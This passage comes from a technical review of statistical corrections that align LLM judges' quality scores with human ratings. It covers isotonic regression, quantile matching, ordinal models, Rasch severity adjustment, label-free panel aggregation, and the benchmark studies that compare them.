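The 4s have a lower average than the 3s, so the two groups merge at 2.83. That is below the average of the 2s, so all three groups merge at 2.88. The correction now treats a 2 and a 4 as equally good, probably because of a few unlucky ratings. Isotonic regression therefore needs a reasonable number of anchors at every judge score. It also gives no value for scores missing from the anchor set, so the evaluator has to choose one, such as the nearest fitted value. Fractional scores are easier because the program can interpolate, so a 4.5 in the worked table would become 3.7.

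### Quantile matching

Quantile matching comes from educational testing, where it puts scores from different tests on a common scale under the name equipercentile equating. It replaces a judge score with the human rating at the same rank:

*g*(*j*) = *F*_H⁻¹(*F*_J(*j*)).

*F*_J(*j*) is the share of anchors that the judge rated *j* or lower. *F*_H⁻¹(*p*) is the lowest rating at which the cumulative share of human ratings reaches *p*.

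In the worked table, the judge's cumulative shares are 20% at 3, 70% at 4 and 100% at 5. The human cumulative shares are 8%, 26%, 58%, 88% and 100% at ratings 1 to 5. A judge score of 3 becomes 2 because 20% lies between the human shares at 1 and 2. A score of 4 stays 4 because 70% lies between the human shares at 3 and 4, and a score of 5 stays 5 because both scales reach 100% there. After this correction, the average is 3.90, still 0.70 above the human average, and the mean absolute error is 0.78.

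The problem is that tied answers all get the rank of the last one among them, so all 50 answers with a 4 are ranked at 70%. If each answer gets the middle rank of its tied group instead, the three judge scores have ranks of 10%, 45% and 85%, which map to human ratings of 2, 3 and 4. The absolute error falls to 0.52. No function of this judge's scores could achieve a lower error, because 2, 3 and 4 are also the median human ratings at the three judge scores.

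The published formula for Subasic and colleagues' version uses the plain cumulative shares. Anyone using quantile matching on a short scale should check how the software handles ties, since this matters more in the worked table than the choice among the other three corrections. The plain rule also always maps the judge's highest score to the highest human rating in the anchor set, even if only one answer received that rating.

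### Predicting ratings or matching their distribution

The table compares all the corrections on the 100 answers used to fit them, so errors on new answers would be slightly higher.

| Correction | 3, 4 and 5 become | Average | Standard deviation | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 4, 5 | 4.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| Offset | 2.10, 3.10, 4.10 | 3.20 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
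| Line | 1.83, 3.08, 4.32 | 3.20 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.80, 3.10, 4.30 | 3.20 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Quantile matching, plain | 2, 4, 5 | 3.90 | 1.04 | 0.78 | 1.04 |
| Quantile matching, middle ranks | 2, 3, 4 | 3.10 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Human ratings | – | 3.20 | 1.11 | – | – |

Isotonic regression has a lower squared error than quantile matching with middle ranks (0.48 against 0.52) but a higher absolute error (0.57 against 0.52). Isotonic regression assigns the mean human rating at each judge score, whereas quantile matching happens to assign the median here. Rounding the isotonic values would remove both differences, because they would become 2, 3 and 4, the same values that quantile matching assigns.

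The best predictions of individual ratings are less spread out than the ratings. People gave a 5 to only 12 of the 30 answers that the judge scored 5, so 4.3 is a better prediction for this group than 5. For a least-squares line, the standard deviation of the predictions is the human standard deviation multiplied by the correlation, here 1.11 × 0.78 = 0.87. The predictions move closer to the human average as the correlation gets weaker.

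This shrinkage is a problem for an evaluator who wants to know how many answers are excellent or terrible. Quantile matching is meant to avoid it, but can't do so fully in the worked table, because three judge scores can become at most three corrected scores. To match the distribution of human ratings exactly, a program would have to split tied answers at random, turning 8 of the 20 answers the judge scored 3 into 1s and the other 12 into 2s, and so on up the scale. The corrected scores would then have the same average and spread as the human ratings, but the expected absolute error would be 0.64 and the expected squared error 0.78.

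On a finer scale, a line can match the human average and spread without random splitting if its slope is the ratio of the two standard deviations. Its squared error is

2 · var(*h*) · (1 − *r*), compared with var(*h*) · (1 − *r*²) for the least-squares line.

Matching the spread therefore multiplies the squared error by 2 / (1 + *r*), an increase of 12% when the correlation *r* is 0.78 and 33% when it is 0.5.

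Like earth mover's distance, quantile matching ignores which judge score belongs to which human rating, so it can't detect a useless judge. If we shuffled the judge's scores in the worked table, the correction would still be 2, 3 and 4, but its expected absolute error would be 1.02. A least-squares line fitted to the shuffled scores would be nearly flat and predict about 3.2 for every answer.

### The quantile-matching benchmark

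In November 2026, Subasic and colleagues published the broadest comparison of such corrections. They used five datasets with human ratings from 1 to 5: BiGGen Bench, FLASK, HelpSteer2, SummEval and UPHELD, a set of multi-turn conversations. The four main judges were GPT-5, Kimi K3 (a very large open model from Moonshot AI), and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. For each combination of judge, dataset and quality being rated, they set aside 30% of the ratings for testing. The table shows the medians across these combinations for some of the 17 methods. The figures for raw scores are calculated from the improvements the paper reports.

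| Method | Mean absolute error | Earth mover's distance | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Few-shot exemplar | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Straight line | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Median scaling | 0.71 | 0.43 | 45% |

Quantile matching reduced the absolute error by 31%. The few-shot exemplar method did slightly better. It averages the human ratings of the anchors whose judge scores are closest to the new score, giving more weight to closer ones. Despite the method's name, it doesn't put examples in the judge's prompt.

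The median Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. A function that never decreases can create ties but can't reverse the order of two answers. Isotonic regression moved the distribution of scores slightly further from the human one, as expected, because it shrinks the spread. Quantile matching came closest to the human distribution, and a version that corrects every rating in the judge's score distribution reduced the distance to 0.24.

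Quantile matching's lead in absolute error is less secure. Its program updates the correction after each new anchor, and the reported results appear to use the update that did best on the test ratings. Isotonic regression was fitted only once, so there were no updates to choose from. When the researchers compared averages at equal amounts of data, quantile matching still led, but its error of 0.61 was close to the 0.63 of the best method fitted once. The paper's conclusion also conflicts with its table of results. The conclusion describes 15 methods, with quantile matching first in 11 of 15 combinations of dataset and metric, but the table has 17 methods, with quantile matching first in 7.

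No method came within 5% of the target error on BiGGen Bench. Subasic and colleagues attribute this to its rubrics, which differ from item to item. A judge's 4 may be too generous under one rubric and correct under another, and a single correction can only average the two. But the target seems to have been the same for all five datasets, so missing it shows only that errors on BiGGen Bench stayed high. Calibration may still have reduced them.

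### Small judges against large ones

Calibration also narrowed the gap between small and large judges. Averaged over the methods, it reduced the difference in absolute error between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5 from about 0.14 to 0.02, and between Qwen3-30B and GPT-5 from about 0.24 to 0.07. Kimi K3 kept a larger lead than GPT-5 did, 0.08 over GPT-OSS-20B and 0.13 over Qwen3-30B.

Subasic and colleagues also tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For three of them, calibration closed only 35 to 46% of the gap to the large judges. Llama 3.2 1B was still 0.32 behind GPT-5 after calibration. The gap between Qwen3.5 2B and GPT-5 grew from 0.08 to 0.20, perhaps because the program failed to read up to 20% of the small model's replies.

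The researchers conclude that a calibrated small judge can replace a much larger one on a task that is uniform enough. That may be true if the only goal is a low average error, but that goal is easy to meet. In the worked table, giving every answer a 3 produces an absolute error of 0.88, slightly better than the raw judge's 0.90, even though the judge's correlation with people is 0.78. Calibration can bring a weak judge's error close to a strong one's by pulling its scores toward the human average. It doesn't improve how the weak judge ranks answers, so the judges' correlations still matter when choosing the best of several answers.

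### Why quantile matching did badly on essays

In the essay audit, Sunkavalli tested three corrections on the Portuguese essays, which people had scored from 0 to 1,000. Each of 200 random splits had up to 100 essays as anchors and 400 others for testing. The table shows the root mean squared error with 100 anchors, averaged over the 12 judges.

| Correction | Error (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
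| Offset | 160 |
| Line | 154 |
| Quantile matching | 178 |

The difference between the offset and the line is too small to show which is better. Both removed most of the error caused by severity, but a lot of error remained. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so predicting the average human score for every essay would give an error of about 180 points. The raw judge scores had a larger error than that on average, and quantile matching had about the same error.

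Sunkavalli attributes quantile matching's poor result to overfitting, meaning that the correction fit chance patterns in the 100 anchors. However, the formulas above predict nearly the same result without any overfitting. The judges' correlations with the human scores averaged 0.515. With a human standard deviation of 180, a least-squares line should have an error of 154 points, and a correction that matches the human spread should have an error of 177. More anchors would therefore have helped little. At correlations this low, adding a constant to the scores gives a lower squared error than matching the spread, for almost any judge whose scores vary less than people's.

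The November benchmark used absolute error on a five-level scale, which is probably why it favoured quantile matching. Its correlations were about as low, so they don't explain the result. Quantile matching with middle ranks also beat isotonic regression on that measure in the worked table. Quantile matching produces whole-number ratings that are often exactly right, but exact matches count for little under squared error on a 1,000-point scale, so that measure favours a line or isotonic regression.

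### A straight line or a flexible curve

A correction can also be more flexible than any of these four. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a Bayesian version of the straight line with a neural network. The Bayesian method starts by assuming that the judge is roughly correct, with an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1, and updates this assumption as anchors arrive. In the other method, the neural network controls how a score moves along the scale, and a program follows this movement from the judge's score to the corrected one. This second method can produce almost any smooth curve.

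Morandi used 1,700 GPT-4 scores in place of human ratings and simulated a judge by applying a formula to them. The formula made the judge about 0.7 points too strict, compressed its scores, added noise, and included an S-shaped bend that a straight line can't correct. The table shows the results on 200 test items. KL divergence measures how much the distributions of corrected and reference scores differ, and is 0 when they are identical.

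| Correction | Anchors | Mean absolute error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Bayesian line | 100 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
| Bayesian line | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| Neural network | 100 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Neural network | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

Adding 1,400 anchors to the first 100 did not improve the linear fit, because 100 were enough to estimate its only two parameters, the intercept and slope. The remaining error came from noise and from the curve in the relationship between judge scores and human ratings. The neural network kept improving with more anchors because it could learn that curve.

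Morandi recommends the line for 50 to 100 anchors and the neural network for 1,000 or more, mainly because the line matched the distribution better with 100. That better match may be luck. When Morandi repeated the experiment 50 times for the line alone, the line's average KL divergence with 100 anchors was 0.060, about the same as the neural network's 0.058 in its single run. The neural network's advantage with 1,500 anchors is more plausible, but it is 0.04 points on a five-point scale, on data built to contain a bend. Isotonic regression could also follow such a bend, but Morandi didn't test it.

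### How many anchors a correction needs

An offset needs the fewest anchors because the evaluator has to estimate only one number. With *n* anchors, the expected squared error is 1 + 1/*n* times what it would be if the evaluator knew the true average difference. If the root-mean-square error in the essay audit would be 159.5 points with unlimited anchors, this formula gives 167 points for 10 anchors, 162 for 30 and 160 for 100, the same errors that Sunkavalli measured.

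Fitting a line also requires estimating a slope, which is difficult with only a handful of anchors because they may all have nearly the same judge score. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) fitted lines for each rubric using random anchor sets of different sizes. With fewer than about 40 anchors, the 95% interval for the result included zero, so the correction couldn't be relied on to help. With five, some of the lines were unusable. The study favours showing the judge the same human-rated answers as examples in its prompt. Morandi instead suggests sharing information between rubrics, so that a new rubric with five anchors starts from the typical line for the others, but tested only one rubric.

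Subasic and colleagues found that the methods they fitted once gained little from more data. Using all the available anchors instead of a tenth of them reduced the error by 4.3%. For the methods that update as anchors arrive, stopping after 200 anchors worked better than five automatic stopping rules. The error after 200 anchors was typically 5 to 6% above the lowest the method reached, compared with about 9% after 100.

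### A hospital jury that was too strict

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) used isotonic regression to correct the scores of a jury of three models: Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Ten models had diagnosed patients at a public hospital in Johannesburg. The jury compared each diagnosis with one agreed by two specialists and rated it from 1 to 5 on accuracy, the list of possible conditions considered at admission, clinical reasoning and patient safety. Its ratings were about one point stricter than the specialists'.

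Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, used the specialists' own ratings of 330 diagnoses to correct the models' scores. They fitted a separate isotonic regression for each of the three models on each of the four qualities, 12 in all, and averaged the corrected scores. Correcting the jury's average directly worked about equally well. On diagnoses left out of the fitting, the corrections significantly reduced both the bias and the root mean squared error. Rank correlations did not change significantly, and weighted kappa improved for only some of the scores.

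A second group of specialists rated 30 of the diagnoses again. Before calibration, their average ratings were much closer to the first group's than the jury's were. After calibration, the jury matched or outperformed the second group on every measure. This comparison favours the jury, because the researchers had calibrated the jury, but not the second group, to the first group's ratings. Isotonic regression also lowers squared error by shrinking scores toward the average, whereas the second group's whole-number ratings kept their full spread.

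The main results show this shrinkage. On a combined score for accuracy, possible conditions and safety, the best model, GPT-5.1, rose from 3.35 to 4.01 after calibration. The hospital ward doctors' diagnoses, which scored lowest, rose from 2.50 to 3.57, so the gap fell from 0.85 to 0.44 points. Bassett and colleagues report that the variation from best to worst fell from 29% to 13%. They attribute this to the scale's upper limit, since calibration must raise a strict judge's scores but can't raise any above 5. That is probably only part of the reason, because isotonic regression shrinks the scores of any judge that predicts human ratings imperfectly, even without an upper limit.

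Calibration also left few scores at the bottom of the scale. In the raw scores, 10 to 18% of each model's diagnoses and 22% of the ward's fell below 2, the threshold for a severe safety risk. In the calibrated scores, fewer than 3% fell below the threshold, even though the researchers had raised it to 2.5. The diagnoses were the same, so the drop is not evidence of how safe they were.

Isotonic regression narrows the gap between GPT-5.1 and the ward, but the narrower gap isn't necessarily more accurate. Shrinking a single score toward the average makes sense because much of its distance from the average may be random error. Most of that error cancels out over about 300 cases, so the difference between two averages needs much less shrinkage. Isotonic regression can therefore improve individual scores while making the systems look more alike than they are, and estimates of averages and pass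 rates need their own corrections.

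## Ordinal models of the judge's errors

Ordinal models predict the probability of each human rating, while the corrections in the previous section turn each judge score into a single number. In the worked table, three of those corrections turn a 4 into about 3.1. Of the 50 answers that the judge scored 4, people rated 20% a 2, 50% a 3 and 30% a 4, and these percentages can't be recovered from the 3.1. An evaluator needs them to estimate how many answers would pass, or to find answers that people may rate much lower than the judge did.

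### Proportional-odds regression

The standard ordinal model assumes that every answer has a hidden quality, a continuous number that nobody observes. Cut points θ₁ < θ₂ < θ₃ < θ₄ divide this quality into five ratings, so a person gives a 2 when the quality lies between θ₁ and θ₂. The model sets quality equal to *βx* plus random noise, where *x* is the judge's score and *β* measures how strongly quality rises with it. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal one, the probability of a human rating of *k* or lower satisfies

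logit P(*h* ≤ *k*) = θₖ − *βx*,

where the logit of a probability *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Subtracting P(*h* ≤ 2) from P(*h* ≤ 3) gives the probability of a 3, and so on.

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed ratings most probable. For the worked table, with *x* = *j* − 4, it gives *β* = 3.37 and cut points of −3.89, −1.52, 0.88 and 3.88. An answer that the judge scored 4 has *x* = 0, so its chance of a human rating of 3 or lower is 1 / (1 + e^−0.88) = 0.71, and its chance of passing is 0.29.

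The proportional-odds assumption is that the same *β* applies at every cut point. One extra point from the judge therefore multiplies the odds of a human rating above any given level by e^3.37, or about 29. The assumption fails if, for example, the judge separates bad answers from mediocre ones well but can't distinguish good answers from excellent ones.

The model estimates how wide a range of hidden quality each human rating covers, instead of assuming that the ranges are equal. Here a rating of 4 covers 3.0 units, while ratings of 2 and 3 cover 2.4 each. The model still treats the steps between the judge's scores as equal, unless the evaluator gives each judge score its own term.

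### The judge as a noisy instrument

An evaluator can also estimate the judge's errors directly from counts, without modeling the hidden quality. This treats the judge as a noisy instrument with an error table, which lists P(*h* | *j*), the probability of each human rating given the judge's score. Dividing each row of the worked table by its total gives the counted percentages below.

| Judge's score | Method | Human 1 | Human 2 | Human 3 | Human 4 | Human 5 |
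|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Counted | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Proportional odds | 37% | 49% | 12% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 | Counted | 0% | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | Proportional odds | 2% | 16% | 53% | 27% | 2% |
| 5 | Counted | 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 5 | Proportional odds | 0% | 1% | 7% | 55% | 38% |

A full table for a five-level scale has five rows of five probabilities. Each row must add up to 1, so it has four free parameters, and the table has 20. The 100 answers provide no data on eight of these, because the judge never gave a 1 or a 2. Proportional-odds regression has only five parameters and can extrapolate to the missing rows. For a judge score of 2, it predicts a human rating of 1 with a probability of about 95%, although no data directly support this.

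Counting also produces zeros that are probably wrong. When the judge gives a 4, the probability of a human 5 is zero in the counted table but 2% in the regression. The difference matters for log loss, the usual measure of predicted probabilities, which is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to the rating that occurred. Log loss is infinite if even one rating that occurred had a predicted probability of zero.

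### A correction with five parameters

*CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) describes an error table that needs few labels because five parameters determine all of its entries. It starts from the judge's whole score distribution *q*, not just its written score.

A simpler approach would be to give the judge a single reliability weight *w*:

corrected probability = *w* · *q* + (1 − *w*) · *π*,

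where *π* is the overall share of each human rating. This can't correct a judge that is consistently one level off. Suppose the judge in the worked table is certain of a 5. People gave a 4 to half of such answers, but only 30% of all human ratings are 4s. Ignoring the judge completely (*w* = 0) therefore gives a 4 a probability of 30%, and trusting it lowers this further. At *w* = 0.5 the 4 gets 15% and the 5 gets 56%. No weight can move probability from the judge's rating to the one next to it.

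CORDIAL moves the judge's rating along the scale and then spreads it over the neighbouring human ratings. It numbers the levels from 0. For a judge rating *y*, the probability of human rating *z* follows a bell-shaped profile around a centre *c*:

G(*z* | *c*) ∝ exp(−*κ*(*z* − *c*)²), with *c* = *sy* + *d*.

The final prediction averages these profiles over the judge's distribution and mixes in the overall human shares:

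P(*z*) = *ρ* Σ *q*(*y*) G(*z* | *sy* + *d*) + (1 − *ρ*) *π*(*z*).

| Parameter | What it does |
|---|---|
| Temperature *τ* | Flattens or sharpens the judge's own probabilities |
| Offset *d* | Moves every rating up or down |
| Gain *s* | Stretches the judge's scale (above 1) or contracts it (below 1) |
| Concentration *κ* | Sets how tightly human ratings cluster around the moved rating |
| Strength *ρ* | Weights the judge against the overall human shares |

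A gain of 1.24 and an offset of −1.66 reproduce the previous section's straight-line fit to the worked table. With *κ* = 1 and *ρ* = 1, the centre for a judge that puts all its probability on 5 (*y* = 4) is 3.30, or 4.30 on the 1–5 scale. The model then gives human ratings of 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 11%, 53% and 36%, close to the counted 10%, 50% and 40%.

### Why the order survives

Wang and colleagues prove that their correction preserves the judge's order, as isotonic regression does, but for whole distributions. They count one distribution as higher than another if it has no more probability than the other at or below any level. If the judge's distribution for answer A is higher than its distribution for answer B, the corrected distribution for A is at least as high as the one for B.

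The proof has three steps. First, when the centre moves up from *c*₁ to *c*₂, the ratio of the new profile to the old one is proportional to exp(2*κ*(*c*₂ − *c*₁)*z*), because the squared terms in *z* cancel. This ratio grows with *z*, so probability moves only toward higher ratings. Next, because the gain is positive, higher judge ratings have higher centres, and a distribution with more weight on high ratings averages over higher profiles. Finally, mixing both predictions with the same human shares can't reverse their order.

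Unrestricted corrections have no such guarantee, and with few labels they often break the order. Wang and colleagues fitted corrections to 20 labels and checked how often neighbouring judge ratings led to clearly reversed predictions. Dirichlet calibration, in which the judge's probability for every rating can affect the prediction for every other, produced such reversals in 45 to 70% of fits, depending on the dataset. CORDIAL produced them in at most 10% of fits, and they remain possible because the tested version also includes other models.

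### How CORDIAL performed

That version is a weighted combination of seven models. Four are variants of the five-parameter correction, and two of these have extra terms for each rating. The other three are proportional-odds regression and two standard methods that rescale the judge's logits. Each five-parameter model starts from the assumption that the judge is nearly right, and averages its predictions over many plausible parameter values instead of using only the best-fitting ones. This averaging reduced the log loss by up to 0.134 with ten or fewer labels, but made no difference with 100 or more.

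The labels were star ratings for three kinds of Amazon products and seven levels of sentiment in transcribed speech from the CMU-MOSEI collection. The language models were Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, all open models. Across the four datasets, four models and five label budgets from 5 to 100, CORDIAL had the lowest log loss of nine methods in 76 of 80 cases. In the other four, its log loss was at most 0.006 higher than the lowest. The table shows some results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

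| Method | Music reviews, 20 labels | Music reviews, 200 labels | Speech, 20 labels | Speech, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities | 1.339 | 1.339 | 5.806 | 5.806 |
| Equal probability for every rating | 1.609 | 1.609 | 1.946 | 1.946 |
| Proportional-odds regression | 0.787 | 0.454 | 1.540 | 1.186 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.982 | 0.449 | 2.020 | 1.221 |
| Combination without the five-parameter models | 0.519 | 0.426 | 1.383 | 1.183 |
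| CORDIAL | 0.473 | 0.420 | 1.330 | 1.172 |

On speech, the raw probabilities were far worse than giving every rating an equal chance, because the model was usually almost certain and often wrong. Dirichlet calibration with 20 labels was also worse than equal chances. Most of CORDIAL's advantage over any single method comes from combining models, since the combination does nearly as well without the five-parameter corrections. The corrections lower the log loss by 0.024 to 0.057 with 20 labels and by at most 0.016 with 100, but they don't make the most probable rating correct more often.

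Putting the same 20 to 100 labelled texts in the prompt as examples gave similar accuracy but a log loss 2.3 to 3.3 times as high. Examples in the prompt may therefore be good enough for guessing individual ratings, but they are a poor way to get trustworthy probabilities.

These tests only loosely resemble judging AI answers. A star rating comes from the person who wrote the review and may reflect experiences they left out of it, whereas a quality rating comes from someone reading the answer. The models are also old and gave their ratings without reasoning first.

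### When a flexible table is better

The unrestricted method, Dirichlet calibration, performs best when there are enough labels. It first had a clear lead at 500 labels on two datasets, 1,000 on the third and 2,000 on the fourth.

A short calculation explains the scale of these numbers. Let *δ* be the amount by which the best possible five-parameter correction falls short of the best unrestricted one, measured in log loss. Estimating *d* parameters from *n* labels adds about *d* / (2*n*) to the expected loss. The two methods are therefore equally good when *δ* + 5 / (2*n*) equals *d*ᵤ / (2*n*), where *d*ᵤ is the number of parameters in the unrestricted method. Solving for *n* gives

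*n*\* = (*d*ᵤ − 5) / (2*δ*).

Dirichlet calibration has 30 parameters on a five-level scale. On music reviews *δ* was about 0.018, so the predicted crossover *n*\* is 25 / 0.036, or about 700 labels, while the observed crossover was 1,000. All four predictions were within a factor of two. But Wang and colleagues measured *δ* with 2,000 labels, after the crossover. An evaluator with 50 labels can't measure it, so the formula is more useful for explaining why small corrections do better than for planning when to switch.

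Wang and colleagues also tested an idea like Morandi's, using parameters fitted on other datasets as the starting assumption for a new one. With five labels, this lowered the log loss on product reviews by 0.017 on average. On speech, a starting assumption learned from reviews alone raised the loss slightly with the fewest labels and lowered it by about 0.014 with 20 to 50 labels.

### Features of the answer

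All of these corrections treat two answers with the same judge output identically. But a judge may underrate long answers in particular. Bridge, the method in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, corrects for such differences by giving people and the judge related hidden scores:

*Z*(judge) = *β* · *Z*(human) + *γ* · *X*.

*X* contains measured features of the answer, such as length, and *γ* contains their effects. People and the judge have separate cut points, which turn the hidden scores into ratings as in proportional-odds regression. If *γ* is negative for length, the judge rates a long answer lower than a short one that people like equally well.

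Nobody observes either hidden score, but the judge's probabilities reveal its own. Fitting has three steps:

1. Get the judge's probability for each rating, from its token probabilities or from repeated runs.
2. Find the judge's cut points, and one hidden score per answer, that reproduce these probabilities as closely as possible.
3. Predict the human ratings from the judge's hidden scores and the features, using proportional-odds regression.

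The second step reduces each distribution to one number, so it can't represent a judge that is split between a 1 and a 5.

The researchers tested six judges, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 8B and Prometheus 2, on 2,780 answers from BiGGen Bench and 5,000 pairwise comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous models' answers. The outcomes of a comparison are also ordered, from a win for the first answer through a tie to a win for the second. With 20 to 320 human labels and no features, Bridge improved accuracy, calibration and log loss over the raw judges. It was never worse than ordinary logistic regression on the judge's probabilities, and did clearly better on BiGGen Bench. A version that ignored the order of the ratings also did well, so using the order may not account for much of the gain. Adding features could improve the predictions further, but by less.

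The features are more useful for describing how judges differ from people. On both benchmarks, all six judges rated long answers lower than people did. For GPT-4.1 on BiGGen Bench, the effect was −0.39 per standard deviation of the length measure, which lowers the odds of exceeding any given cut point by about a third. On Chatbot Arena, all six also undervalued creative, engaging answers and overvalued bold text. There were no significant differences in a smaller set of technical questions.

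This is compatible with the common finding that judges favour long answers, because a judge can prefer long answers and still prefer them less than people do. Only that difference from people matters for predicting human ratings. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) estimates that length raises an answer's chance of winning on MT-Bench, but it doesn't compare this effect with human preferences. Neither study varied length alone, so length may also stand in for other qualities.

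### Separating severity from quality

Comparing systems by their average ratings can be unfair when different judges rate them. Suppose a lenient and a strict judge rate the same 20 answers, with averages of 4.2 and 3.2. The lenient judge then rates system A, which averages 4.0, and the strict judge rates system B, which averages 3.5. A has the higher average, but the strict judge scores about a point lower, so B is probably the better system.

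The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, makes this adjustment on an ordinal scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses the following form for ratings of summaries:

log [P(*k* + 1) / P(*k*)] = *Q* − *S* − *D* − *τ*ₖ.

*Q* is the quality of the summary, *S* the severity of the rater, *D* the difficulty of scoring well on a criterion such as coherence, and *τ*ₖ the threshold between ratings *k* and *k* + 1. If one judge is 1 unit more severe than another, its odds of giving the same summary a 4 instead of a 3 are 2.7 times lower. An average rating combines the effects of all four terms.

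The model can separate a judge's severity from a system's quality only if the judges rate some of the same answers. Without the 20 shared answers, the data above could equally come from a strict judge rating a good system or a fair judge rating a weaker one. If every judge rates every answer, severity affects all systems alike, and the model has much less to correct. In simulations by Katoch and colleagues, a model of this kind had the largest advantage over plain averages when comparisons were unevenly distributed across systems.

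Severity also needs a zero point. A model fitted only to language models' ratings shows which judges are stricter than others, but not whether any is stricter than people. *Rating the Raters* solves this by fixing the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each survey question at values estimated from human ratings, then estimating only the judges' severity and thresholds.

The same study added a term for each combination of judge and question, and found that 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. The nine models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their general severity predicted, but were generally more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. On those three questions the estimated thresholds were also out of order, which suggests that the models weren't using the answer options as a graded scale.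 The models still agreed closely with one another about violence, so an agreement statistic would not have revealed the problem.

The basic model assumes that each rater is equally severe toward every answer, and that all raters are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lists both assumptions as weaknesses. They matter for language models too. In Sunkavalli's essay audit, a severity term would remove the 16.7% of the variance in scores that came from differences in severity, but not the further 14.3% that came from disagreements between judges about particular essays.

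### Combining judges without human labels

With several judges, an evaluator can estimate error tables without any human ratings. The classic method is the Dawid–Skene model from 1979, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests for language models. It assumes that each answer has an unknown true rating and that each judge has a table of P(*j* | true rating). The conditioning runs in the opposite direction from the tables above. A program starts with a guess at the true ratings, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

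1. Estimate each judge's table, and the share of each true rating, from the current guess.
2. Use the tables to calculate new probabilities for the true rating of every answer.

The model also assumes that judges err independently once the true rating is known. When the judge in the worked table gives a 5, the probability of a human 5 is 40%. If a second judge with the same error table also gives a 5, the model raises this to 61%. That is correct if the two judges err independently, but if the second judge just repeats the first, it adds no information and the probability should stay at 40%.

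Real judges often share errors, as the JudgeMoE panel did. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared a panel with the spread of human labels on three sets of language-inference questions. By its measure of error, 32 judges were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 people, and adding more judges would hardly have helped. Both studies used categories rather than quality ratings.

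On ordinal ratings, judges also share errors in level. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven ordinal datasets. In one comparison of five judges with the human labels, the judge's average rating was lower in 31 of 35 cases. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, 36.3% of the human ratings were at level 4 or 5, compared with at most 4.2% of the ratings from any of the five judges. Dawid–Skene would treat this shared harshness as correct, because the error can't be detected from the judges' scores alone.

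Label-free methods are therefore better suited to ranking answers than to estimating their absolute scores. Even for ranking, full error tables need many answers. The tables for five judges on a five-level scale have 125 cells in total, and 86% of these cells contain fewer than five ratings when the judges score 50 summaries. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) replaces the error tables with an ordinal model that gives each judge four cut points and a sensitivity, or 25 parameters in total. Judges whose scores rise more steeply with the estimated quality get more weight. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings of summaries and chat responses for one panel of five judges.

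| Method | Summaries, all 1,600 | Summaries, 50 | Chat, all 360 | Chat, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.521 | 0.526 | 0.672 | 0.668 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.555 | 0.529 | 0.695 | 0.678 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.705 | 0.696 |

This panel was chosen to mix strong and weak judges. Across 30 random panels with 50 items each, AGORA's mean lead over the plain average was only 0.008 on summaries, 0.003 on chat and zero on translations. Its weights are more useful for spotting weak judges, since they correlated at 0.65 to 0.82 with how well each judge agreed with people.

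### How many labels a panel needs

Human labels can correct the errors that judges share, but correcting a panel of judges can require many labels. The most flexible method is a joint table, which stores the average human rating for every combination of judge scores. Seven judges who each score on five levels can produce 78,125 combinations, most of which won't appear in a few hundred labelled answers.

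Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared joint tables with simpler methods, such as averaging the judges and applying isotonic regression. They tested seven judges on four benchmarks, using 20 to 800 labels for fitting. The simpler methods had a lower squared error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. On news summaries, the only benchmark with graded ratings, the error with 32 labels was 0.051 for the simpler methods and 0.056 for the table. With 800 labels, the errors were 0.044 and 0.045. The table performed best with few judges, an average of 1.5 with 32 labels and 2.5 with 800.

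The budget of 32 excludes most of the human labels. The researchers used another 192 summaries to rank the judges and 192 more to choose among the fitted methods, for a total of 416. They suggest using about a quarter of the labels to rank judges, half for fitting and a quarter to choose among the fitted methods. An evaluator who fixes the panel and method in advance can use all the labels for fitting.

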